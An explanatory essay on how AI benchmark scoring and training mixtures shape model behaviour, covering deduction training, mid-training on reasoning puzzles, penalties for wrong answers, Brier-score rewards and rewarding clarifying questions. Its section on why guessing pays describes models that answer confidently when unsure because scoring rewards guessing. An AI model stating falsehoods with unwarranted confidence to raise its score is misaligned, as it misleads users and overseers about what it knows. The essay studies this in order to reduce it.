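One question resembles the tests of missing information in earlier sections. It gives some facts about a school club and asks whether a member named Bonnie often performs in talent shows. The facts leave two possibilities open, so the right answer is "uncertain". The original Llama model answered "true", while a version trained on deduction answered "uncertain". Another question has an odd premise that places Antarctica on a group of islands. The original Qwen model relied on real geography, but a version trained on deduction accepted the premise and reasoned from it. A model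 must do the same to follow a company's unusual house rules.

These are selected examples, and the gains were uneven. Cao and colleagues tried many combinations of student, teacher, puzzle and training method. On one set of everyday explanations, 50 of 64 combinations beat the original model, but on the set with the question about Bonnie, only 41 did. One model that had practised deduction still gave the wrong answer about her. The small models may also have learned their teachers' way of setting out an argument as well as the logic. On the ordinary-language questions, they did better with a teacher from their own model family, even when the other teacher was stronger at the puzzles.

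Xu and Zheng's experiment with KOR-Bench, the test of made-up rules, shows that the mixture of training material matters. They tried 30 mixtures of five kinds of reasoning problem in mid-training, a stage between a model's general training on text and its final training as an assistant. Results for each kind were best when it made up 10% to 40% of the mixture. Because the shares add up to 100%, more practice in one kind always meant less in others, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of adding one kind from the effect of reducing the others.

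After training on a mixture in which 72% of the problems were ciphers and none were counterfactual questions, the model's accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 83.6% to 45.6%. Mid-training on ordinary educational web pages lowered it even more, to 29.2%, so a lack of practice on counterfactual questions can't be the whole explanation.

Extra training afterwards raised scores almost everywhere, but it didn't narrow any of the 240 gaps between pairs of domains by as much as five points. This result is less decisive than it seems, because the method could shift a gap by at most about seven points. After the later training, models mid-trained on the cipher-heavy mixture and on an even mixture had nearly the same overall accuracy (65.9% and 66.1%), and a model without mid-training had 65.3%.

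The evidence for wider transfer was weak. The score on one outside test rose by 6.4 points, but the mid-training data included problems from the same family. On CounterBench, a test of counterfactual reasoning that the data did not directly cover, scores did not improve for any type of question. Xu and Zheng say that their outside tests don't establish general transfer.

### Why guessing pays

Benchmarks can also influence training through their scoring rules. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that most tests lead models to answer confidently when they are unsure.

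Models develop a tendency to state falsehoods before any benchmark is involved. A model first learns to predict text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could use to work them out. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know", and they wanted to explain why models still guess after that training.

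Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never lowers a model's score, however unsure the model is. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine score answers this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Their solution is to subtract points for errors and tell the model how many. Let t be the confidence above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

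p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

| Chance of being right | Average score without a penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%. The 2026 version has the correct figure.)

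A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know," while the other guesses and gets 10 right. Without a penalty, the model that guesses wins 70 to 60. With a penalty of 3 points for each of its 30 errors, it scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the other model still scores 60.

The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests a simple way to reduce errors on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results when the prompt didn't mention how answers would be scored. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

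| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score | Net score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check cut Gemini's errors from 28% of the questions to 9%, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the prompt did state the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, the models used it to choose the better of two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

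This is good evidence that the choice of score can make a useful technique look harmful, but it doesn't show that any developer has rejected a technique for that reason. Developers can also reduce guessing without changes to the benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and several models from 2026 readily abstained in the satellite image tests described earlier.

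Stating the penalty creates a problem, as the researchers acknowledge, because real users seldom say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model might follow a stated threshold well and still misjudge the risk when a customer asks about the load limit of a lift without stating one. The rule also covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it can't score a hedged answer or a question to the user. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be true and still be wrong for that user. Kalai and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover such ambiguity.

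Penalties for errors have a long history in human exams, including older versions of the American SAT and India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. AI benchmarks have only partly adopted them. Kalai and colleagues mention a recent net score that subtracts a point for each error, which corresponds to t = 0.5, and suggest stating the rule in its prompts. Artificial Analysis, whose leaderboard penalizes hallucinated answers, also publishes hallucination rates. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is presumably a share of the questions the model didn't get right, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly.

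### Rewarding doubt and good questions

Scoring rules have a more direct effect when developers use them as training rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that rewarding only right answers often makes models' confidence less accurate and leads to more false answers in other domains. The researchers had models state their confidence with each answer and added a penalty to the reward called the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

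Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some kind of question. If it always claims to be certain, its average Brier score is 0.6. If it states 40%, the average is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, the lowest it can get, so the model does best by stating its actual accuracy. Training with this reward improved both the models' accuracy and their confidence estimates.

Accurate confidence estimates would help a model decide when to ask the user a question, but not what to ask. QuestBench found that models that could solve a complete problem often failed to identify the missing fact in an incomplete one. Training models to identify what is missing requires rewarding the question itself.

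The experiments that removed information from tasks suggest how a developer could reward a model for asking useful questions. They already include a complete version of each task, a record of what is missing and a simulated user to supply it. The reward for a question could be the increase in the model's success rate once it has the reply, minus a small penalty for interrupting. As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 0.05 and a reply raises the success rate on a vague task from 20% to 80%. The reward is then 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. On a clear task the reply doesn't help, so the reward is −0.05. A model that asked every time would therefore do worse than one that asked only when it needed to.

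Jain and Sandhu found that simulated customers often volunteer information before the agent asks for it. A model trained with such customers would get little practice asking questions and might learn to wait for details that real users never mention.

### What outsiders can infer about closed models

Experiments by Cao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues show how training affected open models with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Other researchers can repeat these experiments, but much larger models may generalize better. For the leading commercial models, outsiders usually see only the scores. When researchers introduced HELM in 2022, they knew "almost nothing" about how developers had trained some of the models they tested. Anthropic was unusually specific in naming the two models it trained on look-alike scenarios.

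Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2025 paper, say that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. This is credible, but they don't document any particular decision. A model that recites fixes from SWE-bench Verified or knows ARC's colours has seen the material in training, but that doesn't show why the developer included it or how much lower the score would have been without it.

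Rising scores are also hard to interpret, because a developer that adds training tasks resembling the benchmark usually improves other things at the same time. To separate the effects, the developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with those tasks and one with other material, and test both on the benchmark and on unrelated work. Kutasov and colleagues did something close to this for ethical behaviour. A comparable experiment would show whether leaving clarification requests out of training makes a model worse at asking for clarification.

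Developers also have reasons to train abilities that benchmarks ignore. Claude Code regularly asks users to clarify vague requests, although hardly any widely reported test gives credit for that. Customers may complain or cancel if the model guesses wrong and wastes hours of their time, so the company has a reason to reduce such guesses.
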